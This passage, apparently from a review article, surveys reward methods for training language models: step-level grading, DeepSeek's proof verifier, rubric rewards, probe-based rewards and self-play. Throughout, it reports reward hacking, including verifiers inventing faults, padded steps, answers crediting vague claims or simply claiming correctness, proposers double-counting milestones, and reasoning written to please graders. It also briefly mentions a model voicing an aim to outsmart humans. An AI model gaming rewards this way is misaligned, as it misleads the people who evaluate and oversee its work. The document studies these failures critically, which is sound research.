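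The models nevertheless improved. Wang and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on sets of 919 or 4,000 mathematics problems. The largest model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 68.6% to 71.8%, compared with 69.6% after ordinary GRPO and 70.9% with the best competing method. The lead over GRPO ranged from 2.2 to 3.5 points across the three models. Every method started from the same model, so the comparison is reasonably fair, but the main results cover only mathematics. Wang and colleagues describe further tests in programming, common sense and formal logic as favourable, but the figures they give to support their claim of generalisable reasoning are the six mathematics scores.

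Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, give much fuller results for untrained subjects, with a method for looped language models. A looped model runs its text through the same layers several times before it writes each word. The model in this study, Ouro, makes four passes, and it is possible to read off a prediction of the next word after each. GRPO adjusts the probability that the last pass gives to the chosen word. The new method, RLTT, adjusts a weighted combination of all four:

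ω₁ log P₁ + ω₂ log P₂ + ω₃ log P₃ + ω₄ log P₄

Pₜ is the probability of the word after pass t, and the weights ω add up to 1. The title is a little misleading, because the method doesn't check whether the intermediate passes are any good. The attempt still gets 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky right answer reinforces all four passes. An earlier method, LSRL, graded the intermediate passes by turning each internal state into text and having another language model score it, which is extra computation that Williams and Tureci avoid.

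They trained Ouro only on MATH, for 140 steps, with the same problems and settings for both methods. These are the results for the version with 2.6 billion parameters, in per cent:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.6 | 79.0 | 86.0 |
| Average of five mathematics tests | 38.8 | 42.5 | 51.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.7 | 19.7 | 38.4 |
| MMLU-ST (science and technology) | 84.4 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
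| ARC-C (school science) | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 61.3 | 61.3 | 64.6 |

On average, RLTT beat GRPO by 8.7 points in mathematics and by 6.6 on the four other tests. Most of the 6.6-point lead comes from GPQA, and the average lead on the other three tests is 2.5 points. The GRPO model scored 19.7% on GPQA, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of its responses ended before it gave an answer. The tests outside mathematics cut each response off at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), and Williams and Tureci report that the GRPO model often reached this limit on GPQA, whereas the RLTT model had learned to write shorter solutions.

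On MATH-500, RLTT led by 36 points (78.4% to 42.4%) with a limit of 1,024 tokens, by 14.4 points at 2,048, by 8.4 at 3,072 and by 9.0 at 4,096. A shortage of space therefore accounts for much of the lead under tight limits, but RLTT keeps a clear advantage in mathematics when both models have more room. There is no similar comparison for GPQA. Reaching an answer in fewer words is a useful skill that did carry over to science questions, but it is not the same as reasoning better about science.

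### A verifier for whole proofs

Many mathematical problems require a proof and have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to grade proofs, then used it to train another to write them. This verifier reads the whole argument, lists any faults and gives a single score: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one that is sound overall but has small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. It judges the steps without scoring each one separately, much like grading a whole answer with a rubric.

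Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its score came to theirs. But if the experts had given a proof 0, the verifier could earn full reward by also giving it 0 and inventing a fault to justify the score. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a third model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults existed, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the fault reports, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, the improvement partly measures how well the verifier learned to earn high ratings from that model.

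The proof writer has to assess its own work as well. Leaving aside a requirement about format, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its self-assigned score × quality of its self-assessment)

Suppose the verifier gives a proof 0.5. A model that admits the gaps and also gives itself 0.5 earns up to 0.62, which is 0.38 for the proof and 0.24 for the self-assessment. If it claims the proof is perfect, its self-assigned score is off by 0.5, so the self-assessment adds at most 0.12 and the total is at most 0.50. For a proof that scores 0, the model can still earn up to 0.24 by assessing it honestly, but it earns nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The best strategy is to find and fix the faults before submitting the proof.

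As the writer improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. For each new proof, the system ran the verifier many times and had the meta-verifier check the faults the verifier reported. A proof got a score of 1 if no run found a genuine fault. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with the experts' judgements.

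The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. The model needed a great deal of computation at test time to achieve them. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 assessments of each, then improved the best proofs over up to 16 rounds.

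It is harder to tell how much the learned verifier contributed. The paper compares the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 of its own problems, and the model did best in every branch of mathematics they covered. But the three models also differ in size, data and training, and DeepSeek's own verifier graded the answers, which favours the model trained to satisfy it. A better baseline would have been a version of the same model trained on final answers. All the tests are also in proof-based mathematics, so the results show a large gain in that subject but not whether it transfers to others.

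### Padding, exploits and cost

Scoring each step gives a model more ways to earn undeserved reward. When the grader averages the steps, the pencil solution gets 0.5. Adding four true but useless lines, such as "43 is an odd number", would raise its score to 0.75, because six of its eight steps would be correct. Palandye and colleagues' process-only model did write overlong solutions despite the length penalty, although their experiment doesn't establish whether it was padding them for reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) treats a bias towards length as one symptom of a broader tension between raising a proxy score and improving the reasoning it is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues' grader doesn't reward padding because it ignores extra steps. Counting only the worst step also removes the incentive to pad, but it gives a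 model a reason to leave out any step it might get wrong.

Learned graders have less obvious weaknesses. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on their scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, the scores from two process reward models followed the correctness of the final answer much more closely than the validity of the steps, and lucky guesses got about as much credit as good solutions. A developer who replaced an outcome reward with one of these graders would get something close to the old reward, with the grader's errors added. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings of another weakness, that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

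DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models for R1's reasoning tasks because of such exploits. Its proof verifier, published later in 2025, suggests that developers can manage them if they keep retraining the grader and have another model check its work. This takes a lot of resources, and DeepSeek still needed mathematicians to label the first proofs. Outside mathematics, it may be unclear what counts as a correct step. When an agent searches the web or edits files, the value of an action often depends on what happens afterwards, so developers have to estimate it from the final result. This brings back part of the problem that step scores were meant to solve.

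Rewarding visible reasoning can also make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its answer, because the model may learn to write steps that satisfy the grader while reaching the answer another way. Developers can reduce this risk by rewarding only steps they can check or by leaving part of the reasoning unrewarded. Lightman and colleagues argue, however, that step rewards favour reasoning that people can follow and endorse.

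## Rewarding answers against written criteria

DeepSeek's verifier could grade whole proofs because mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof correct. Many requests have no single right result. Someone who asks how to treat a sprained ankle, or who wants a report on the research into a rare disease, could get many different good answers, and no answer key would cover them all. Developers who want to train on such requests often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular question. A judge model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. In the simplest version,

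reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the rubric for the ankle question gives 5 points for advising rest and ice, 3 for explaining which symptoms need a doctor, and 2 for saying when to start exercising again. An answer that leaves out only the symptoms scores (5 + 2) / (5 + 3 + 2) = 0.7. An answer that covers only rest and ice scores 0.5, so GRPO can use the difference in training even though neither answer is complete. A developer can also read and edit the criteria, which is harder with a reward model trained on human votes.

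Under the same formula, padding can raise the expected score. The model doesn't see the rubric while it writes, so it has to guess the criteria. If an extra remark has a one in ten chance of satisfying the missing 3-point criterion, it adds 0.03 to the expected score, and this rubric has no penalty for it. "See a doctor if you are worried" names no symptoms, but a lenient judge may accept it and raise the score to 1. The score would still be 1 if the model also added three paragraphs on the anatomy of the ankle or recommended the wrong dose of painkiller.

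*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from chemistry. The rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky, and an answer that adds an irrelevant remark about acidic conditions still gets full marks. A rubric can penalise faults, but only if someone foresees them.

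### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tried this kind of training on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote the rubrics from a reference answer to each question, with an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric. A rubric written this way can contain much of an answer key, divided into criteria. In one example, a patient with dangerously acidic blood needs sodium bicarbonate. The rubric gives 5 points for using the right formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and 4 for explaining why a full correction at once would be risky.

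The model was Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o-mini judged 16 attempts per question. In two comparison runs, the judge simply rated each answer from 1 to 10, either with no guidance or with the reference answer in view. The rubric runs used either the weighted sum or an overall rating from a judge that had read the rubric. These are the scores in the paper's first version, in per cent:

| Reward | HealthBench (1,000 questions) | GPQA-Diamond |
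|---|---|---|
| No training | 8.2 | 30.3 |
| Rating without guidance | 24.9 | 34.1 |
| Rating with the reference answer | 31.6 | 37.8 |
| Weighted sum, o3-mini rubrics | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Weighted sum, GPT-4o rubrics | 29.8 | 30.3 |
| Rating with o3-mini rubrics | 31.1 | 38.6 |
| Rating with GPT-4o rubrics | 31.9 | 36.6 |

The best HealthBench score is 28% higher, in relative terms, than the score from unguided ratings. In the revised paper, the largest gains are 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. But a judge given the reference answer did almost as well, and the rubrics came from those same reference answers, so much of the benefit probably comes from the information in the answers rather than the checklist form. The weighted sum, the more transparent method, did worse than an overall rating.

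HealthBench closely resembles the medical training in both subject and grading method, since it consists of medical conversations and a judge model applies criteria written by physicians. GPQA-Diamond is less similar because it has multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so a model can't gain just by writing answers that a judge model scores highly. However, Gunjal and colleagues chose their science questions to match its topics. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is also uncertain, because the best rubric model's score of 38.6% had a standard deviation of 4 points over four evaluations, and Alibaba's own instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.0% without this training.

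### When the score and the quality part ways

*Rubrics as Rewards* reports scores after 300 training steps. Another Scale AI team, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), studied a longer run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate and more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then scored the same answers against the same rubrics, and these scores were not used in training.

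With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. The share of this credit that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In many cases, the judge credited an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or inferred a statement that the answer never made. Crediting the vague line about seeing a doctor would be a mistake of this sort.

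HealthBench scores followed the same pattern as the panel's. They rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, they reached 31.9% and stayed close to that level. A better judge evidently solves much of this problem, at least for runs of this length.

Training against a rubric can still make answers worse in ways the rubric leaves out. The panel models compared answers from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against answers from the untrained model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they could see the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they couldn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

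The structure of the rubrics probably explains this. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% concerned errors or things to avoid. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Adding penalties may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues included criteria for common pitfalls, and removing them left the HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%.

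In the comparison without rubrics, though, the panel was told to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer, so the comparison wasn't neutral about length. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The panel also consists of models, which may share blind spots, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once.

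Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found an even larger decline with a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on the hardest part of HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini's score for the test answers climbed to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. After similar training on science rubrics, the score on ResearchQA, a test of long answers to research questions, fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Every late answer in that run hit the length limit, so some of the fall may come from answers being cut off.

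Their remedy is to leave out a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for all attempts at a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score between steps 400 and 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on HealthBench and from 50.4% to 57.4% on ResearchQA, but hardly changed the peak scores. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak of 67.5% would therefore have produced a better model than using the remedy and continuing to train.

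Stopping in time requires a second judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for every attempt. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probable those answers are under the same model without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to produce what the rubrics require. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score.

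Rubrics can also stop being useful when too many answers get full marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that late in training, all eight attempts met every criterion in 41.2% of groups, so GRPO could learn nothing from the rubric in those groups. Some answers had earned high scores merely by claiming to be correct.

### Rewriting the criteria during training

If a fixed rubric becomes less useful, the developer can update it as the model changes. In Rezaei and colleagues' method, o3-mini compares answers from the current model with answers from an earlier version. It turns the differences into new criteria, about eight per question, and adds them to a human-written rubric. The researchers report improvements of up to 8% over fixed rubrics on tests including GPQA and two general chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

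Scale AI has a commercial interest in this result. In a talk abstract, *New Frontier of AI*, the company says that changing rubrics outperform fixed human-written ones and reduce reward hacking, and recommends training environments such as its own Scale Gymnasium. Its studies of how fixed rubrics fail support the same sales argument. The measurements may still be right, but results from other groups carry more weight.

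*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train a model with 8 billion parameters that searches the web and scientific papers and writes reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes criteria for each question using documents from a web search. During training, GPT-4.1 reads the model's latest attempts and adds criteria for new strengths and faults. For example, if the model copies passages word for word to make its citations look precise, GPT-4.1 can add a penalty for copying. The system discards any added criterion on which all attempts score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most.

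This training raised the model's HealthBench score from 38.1% to 52.8% and its ResearchQA score from 68.5% to 75.7%, compared with the same model after supervised training alone. The gains are large, but they combine the effects of reinforcement learning and changing the rubrics. Separating the two would require a run with fixed rubrics.

Favouring the criteria that best separate the attempts may also be risky. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives such criteria more weight, and its HealthBench score late in training was 27.0%, compared with 28.2% for the run with no remedy. They suggest that the method concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit. *DR Tulu* also writes new criteria, including penalties, so the result may not apply to it.

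New criteria can drift as well. In *EvoLM* (2026), where the rubrics develop together with the model, the share of criteria that check correctness fell from 26.0% to 9.7% in one set-up. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops when the rubric and the model depend on each other. A changing rubric makes exploits the model has already learned less reliable, but the developer then has to check the rubric as well as the model.

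### A reward from the model's own features

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, presents a method that avoids having a judge read every attempt. Language models often represent abstract properties, such as whether a statement is likely to be true, in their internal activity. Researchers call these representations features, and a small classifier called a probe can read them.

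The researchers used this to reduce false claims by Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out factual claims in Gemma's answers and check them by web search, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's internal activity. When a probe flags a claim as probably false, Gemma keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes estimate whether the retraction or correction succeeded, and the reward is that estimate multiplied by scores for clarity and relevance. These probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training can't earn a reward just by changing its internal activity.

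The full system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Most of the reduction came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote, choosing the best of 32 candidates each time. The trained model on its own made only 10% fewer false claims. It still made about 63 claims per answer, so the reduction didn't come from saying less. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of the reward at about $3,800 for 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

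Nine of ten general benchmark scores changed by no more than one percentage point, including GPQA (26.3% to 27.3%) and GSM8K (72.3% to 73.0%), while MMLU fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. This is some evidence that the training did no broad harm, but the tests were not very sensitive. The original model scored 23.3% on MATH in this evaluation, compared with a published 83.8%, and its GPQA score was close to chance. The main result also depends on Gemini, which both labelled the data for the probes and judged the outcome, although the researchers checked samples by hand.

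A probe has a narrower target than a rubric. It can make one property easy to reward, but the developer still has to decide which properties matter and needs a reliable source of labels for each.

### A wider target or a new one?

Rubrics let developers train on a wider range of requests, but they mostly set a new fixed target for answers, which is to cover the points a rubric is likely to list. High scores on HealthBench or ResearchQA can't rule this out, because both use rubrics themselves, as do the other two main tests in *DR Tulu*. A model could improve on all four by learning to mention more facts and add more disclaimers.

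Mahmoud and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model can get better at satisfying unfamiliar rubrics without its answers getting better overall. Their medical model trained with the stronger judge raised its HealthBench score from 21% to 31%, although physicians had written the HealthBench criteria independently of the training rubrics. But when the panel rated its answers to the same questions without a rubric, the average overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41 out of 7.

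Tests with other forms of grading gave mixed results. The gain on GPQA-Diamond was small and uncertain. *Autorubric* (2026) tested a rubric-trained model on IFEval, which uses a program to grade answers. Scores did not decline on eight of nine types of instruction, but the overall improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.28).

Other results are more encouraging. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on expert-written rubrics improved results on unfamiliar agent benchmarks for models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. In *QUBRIC*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a model only on instruction-following data and report an average gain of 6.3 points on three benchmarks of legal, moral and narrative reasoning. The gains were concentrated in aspects related to reasoning, so longer answers alone would not easily explain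 them. But the researchers also rewrote the training questions into concrete scenarios that a judge could assess more reliably, and discarded those from which the model had little to learn, so the rubrics may account for only part of the improvement.

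## Self-play: models that set their own tasks

The methods described so far need people to supply the tasks, which may be exam questions, software issues or prompts with a rubric. In self-play, a model produces its own tasks. The idea comes from games such as Go, where the program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so researchers usually give a language model two roles, a proposer that writes problems and a solver that attempts them. The proposer doesn't need a published test as a template, so self-play looks like a way to avoid training towards a fixed target.

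### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained language models on Python puzzles that the models made themselves. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add 3, so that an input of 4 gives 11. The solver gets one of three tasks: predict the 11 from the program and the 4 (deduction), find an input that makes the program return 11 (abduction), or write the program from input-output pairs and a short description (induction). In induction, the solver sees only half of the pairs and the grader also checks the others, so a program that merely lists the known cases fails.

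The proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to find the output. The answer key can therefore be right even when the model could not have solved its own puzzle. The system accepts a puzzle only if the program runs, avoids a list of risky packages and returns the same output twice. (A program that tosses a coin would still pass the last check half the time.)

The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds:

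- 0, if the solver always or never solves the puzzle
- 1 − solve rate, otherwise

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. One success in 8 would earn 0.875, and four would earn 0.5. Zhao and colleagues say this favours moderate difficulty, but the formula actually pays most for a puzzle that the solver only just manages. The limited number of attempts moderates this, because a very hard puzzle usually gets no successes and so earns nothing. With eight attempts and a true solve rate of p, the expected reward is

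1 − p − (1 − p)⁸

The average reward is highest when the solve rate p is about 26%, and a puzzle with a 1% solve rate earns only 0.07 on average. With 16 attempts, the reward would peak at a solve rate of about 17%, so the number of attempts helps determine how hard the puzzles become.

The same model plays both roles and learns from both rewards. It starts with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. For each new deduction or abduction puzzle, the model gets a prompt with some earlier puzzles and an instruction to write a different one.

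### Transfer to mathematics

Zhao and colleagues report that this practice with code raised the average score on six mathematics tests by 10.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B (from 27.5% to 38.4%) and by 15.2 points for its Coder version (from 23.9% to 39.1%). The trained Coder version also averaged 50.4% across mathematics and code, 1.8 points more than the best earlier model in the comparison, which had trained on 57,000 curated mathematics problems.

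That lead depends on the starting model. The earlier model started from the general Qwen2.5-7B, and the Absolute Zero model with the same starting point scored 46.8%, 1.8 points less than the earlier model. Zhao and colleagues also point out that six models trained on curated programming tasks gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics. But four of the six started from Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5-7B, which already scored 37.0%. The two that started from the Coder version gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than the 15.2 points gained by the Absolute Zero model that started from it.

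The instruction-following version's 37.0% also puts the final scores of 38.4% and 39.1% in perspective. Much of the gain may come from getting a model that has only been through pre-training to answer exam questions properly, as in the experiments where coin-toss rewards improved Qwen models. A run with random rewards would have helped to separate the two explanations. Llama-3.1-8B improved only from 3.4% to 6.8% in mathematics. (It also produced occasional disturbing passages, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason for human oversight, though a few odd passages are weak evidence of a learned goal.)

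The choice of puzzles evidently mattered too. The mathematics average was 32.0% with deduction puzzles alone, compared with 38.4% with all three kinds. Training only the solver, without rewarding the proposer, gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the proposer's reward.

### An independent test

Hu and colleagues included three Absolute Zero models in their comparison of 18 open models, and their figures seem to contradict the claim of transfer. The 7-billion-parameter Coder version gained 30.12 points in its training subject, code, and lost 23.31 points in all others. (Another table in the same paper gives the loss as 38.80.) The results for the individual tests outside code, in per cent, are less one-sided:

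| Test | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 11.4 | 80.1 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 49.6 | 66.2 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 14.1 | 36.9 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| TabFact (checking statements against tables) | 22.8 | 76.1 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 23.3 | 39.5 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 62.2 | 59.2 |
| FinBench (finance) | 58.0 | 50.4 |
| LegalBench (law) | 61.7 | 17.5 |

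All four mathematics scores rose, which agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who tested only mathematics and code. The negative total comes almost entirely from LegalBench, which dominates Hu and colleagues' weighted average. If each of the nine tests counts equally, performance outside code rises by about 14 points.

The size of these changes probably has more to do with answer format than with reasoning. Before self-play, the model solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, in this evaluation, but Zhao and colleagues measured 69.3% for the same starting model on a stricter version. The model had only been through pre-training, and Hu and colleagues tested every model with its default chat format, so its responses may often have lacked an answer that could be graded. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.3% on TabFact before self-play, far below chance.

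Self-play may have taught the 7-billion-parameter model to format its answers in a way that suited most of the graders but not LegalBench's. If so, the 30-point gain in code is as doubtful as the loss in law. Hu and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that reinforcement learning itself limits transfer, since this model used almost no outside data. The other two sizes don't show this pattern. The 3-billion-parameter model lost 6.3 points in code and gained 2.6 elsewhere, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained 25.0 in code and 24.3 elsewhere. Together, the two studies are reasonable evidence that self-made code puzzles help Qwen models score higher in mathematics, but the effect on legal reasoning remains unknown.

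### Games and software as sources of tasks

A model that invents tasks from nothing tends to repeat itself. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models write 1,000 requests each. They estimated that GPT-5.5 produced about 11 distinct kinds of request and DeepSeek-V4 about 12. The most varied set, estimated at 29 kinds, came from prompts that drew on a whole pool of existing instructions. Several newer designs therefore take their variety from outside the model.

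Games are one source of tasks. In SPIRAL, a model plays against itself in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The rules determine the winner, and the opponent gets stronger as the model does. People still choose the games, and skill at them may not transfer to other tasks.

Software can also supply the tasks. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer acts in an environment before it writes the task. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, it might find a bill, pay it and send a flatmate a message. The proposer then describes the outcome as a task. The system saves the state of the apps at the end and at any milestones the proposer has marked. The solver earns full reward for reaching the same final state. Otherwise, its reward is the share of milestones it reached. If each of the three steps were a milestone, a solver that found and paid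 the bill but didn't send the message would earn two thirds of the full reward.

This design ensures that the outcome is reachable, because the proposer has just reached it. The milestones also let the solver learn from groups of attempts that all fail, as step scores do in mathematics.

However, the proposer earns extra reward for every milestone it marks. The system treats two milestones as duplicates only if they record the same change and have similar descriptions, so a proposer could in principle describe one change in two different ways and be rewarded for it twice.

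The trained 30-billion-parameter agent completed 59.67% of AppWorld's test tasks, compared with 62.65% for training on human-written tasks and 51.93% for the best competing self-play method. AppWorld's data took five months of human effort to generate, so coming within 3 points without human-written training tasks saves substantial human effort. But the agent practised in the same apps in which it was tested, so the result is little evidence of how well it would perform in unfamiliar software.

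### Open-ended tasks from documents

Documents are a broader source of tasks. In SPICE, a proposer uses a large collection of texts to write questions with short answers that a simple rule can check. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to tasks with no single right answer. Its proposer, the Challenger, reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task that asks for a long answer, a summary, a plan or another piece of writing. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, writes a rubric from the same article. The solver doesn't get the article and has to search for the information.

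For an article about a bridge collapse, the rubric might require the date and the cause of the failure. The Challenger's reward is highest when the solver meets half the criteria on average, and falls to zero when it meets all or none. Training ran for three iterations, each with 20 steps for the Challenger and 20 for the solver.

The comparison models trained on about 9,000 curated prompts, with rubrics from stronger models but the same judge to apply them. These are average scores over eight open-ended benchmarks and seven tests with short factual answers:

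| Starting model | Tests | Before training | Curated prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-ended | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Open-ended | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Open-ended | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short answers | 45.9 | 56.3 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Short answers | 54.0 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Short answers | 40.0 | 48.6 | 49.2 |

SCOPE was ahead in five of the six comparisons, but often by only a point or two, and another training run could reverse leads that small. The self-made tasks seem to have worked about as well as the curated ones. The short-answer tests are better evidence of transfer, because they have known answers and neither method trained on such questions. Part of the gain on those tests probably comes from learning to use the search tool. Qwen3-8B gained 4.1 of its 7.8 points in the first iteration. Kwan and colleagues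 chose that iteration as the baseline for a later analysis because earlier checkpoints hadn't yet learned the search format.

The difference was clearer in creative writing, which depends little on looking up facts. Training on curated prompts lowered the scores of Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B by 3.9 and 2.0 points, while SCOPE raised them by 3.5 and 3.9. A language model graded these answers too, so the result may partly reflect its biases.

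In self-play, reward hacking can start in either role, because both have a reward to exploit. When Kwan and colleagues removed the penalty for long answers, Qwen3-8B learned to shorten its reasoning to make room for longer answers. After three iterations, its open-ended average had fallen from 37.7 to 32.8. When they removed the check that each task concerns its source document, the Challenger drifted towards generic tasks that still earned middling rubric scores, and the average ended at 37.4.

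### Wrong labels

Self-play often works for a few rounds and then stalls. Sometimes this happens because the proposer falls behind the solver. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training their proposer, the Challenger, after the first iteration, the solver gained only 0.8 points over the next two, compared with 3.4 in the full system. The tasks had become too easy for the solver, whose average rubric score had reached 0.71. Systems that train both the proposer and the solver also stall.

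R-Zero, a 2025 method for mathematics, is a much-studied case. It has no program to work out the right answer, so it takes the solver's most common answer as the label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, give the reward for the question writer as

1 − 2 × |agreement − ½|

minus a penalty for repetition. Agreement is the share of answers that match the most common one. Suppose the solver answers a question eight times and gets 12 four times, 15 three times and 20 once. Agreement is one half, so the question earns the maximum before the penalty, and 12 becomes the label. If the right answer is 15, and a new group of attempts splits the same way, GRPO gives every 12 an advantage of +1 and every 15 an advantage of −1. The solver becomes more likely to repeat its mistake.

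The method also keeps only questions with agreement close to one half, where the majority answer is least certain. An ambiguous question can split the answers as evenly as a hard one and receive as much reward. In Absolute Zero, Python supplies the answer, so the solver's errors can't become labels in this way.

Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked in round 4, levelled off, and began to decline in round 9. Yu and colleagues describe a related experiment in which a 7-billion-parameter model that reused its own labels improved from 45.3 to 50.6 over three iterations, then gained little or nothing from further training. They suggest that errors in the labels had accumulated.

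A frozen judge causes a different problem on open-ended tasks, because the solver can eventually meet every criterion the judge can apply. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore also trains the judge, teaching it to prefer the solver's answers to the question writer's, and answers assembled from solved subtasks to answers written in one go. The paper reports improvement through at least ten iterations, while R-Zero and another earlier method declined after two.

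The preferred answer in these pairs will not always be the better one, and assembled answers are probably longer, so the judge could learn to favour length. The system also relies on some outside data, because its judge starts as an existing reward model trained on preference data.

### Repetition and lack of new information

Even correct labels don't help much if the questions keep testing the same skill. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share many word sequences. "How many legs do seven spiders have?" and "A shop sells batteries in packs of eight. How many are in seven packs?" have few words in common, but both require only 7 × 8. R-Diverse, a successor from 2026, therefore compares questions by the skills they need and also penalises repeats of questions from earlier rounds.

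Wang and colleagues' run suggests that such repetition is hard to notice. They tracked two measures of variety in wording, along with the variance of the rewards and the randomness of the model's output, and none of the four gave a clear warning of the decline. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a self-play system for software tools, prevents the narrowing by giving the question writer a subject area and a number of tools for each task. This works around the problem by having people specify the variety.

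There is also a more basic doubt about whether a model can learn anything new from itself. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, argue that self-play stalls when it produces more data without more learnable information. They use a measure that splits the shortest description of some data into two parts:

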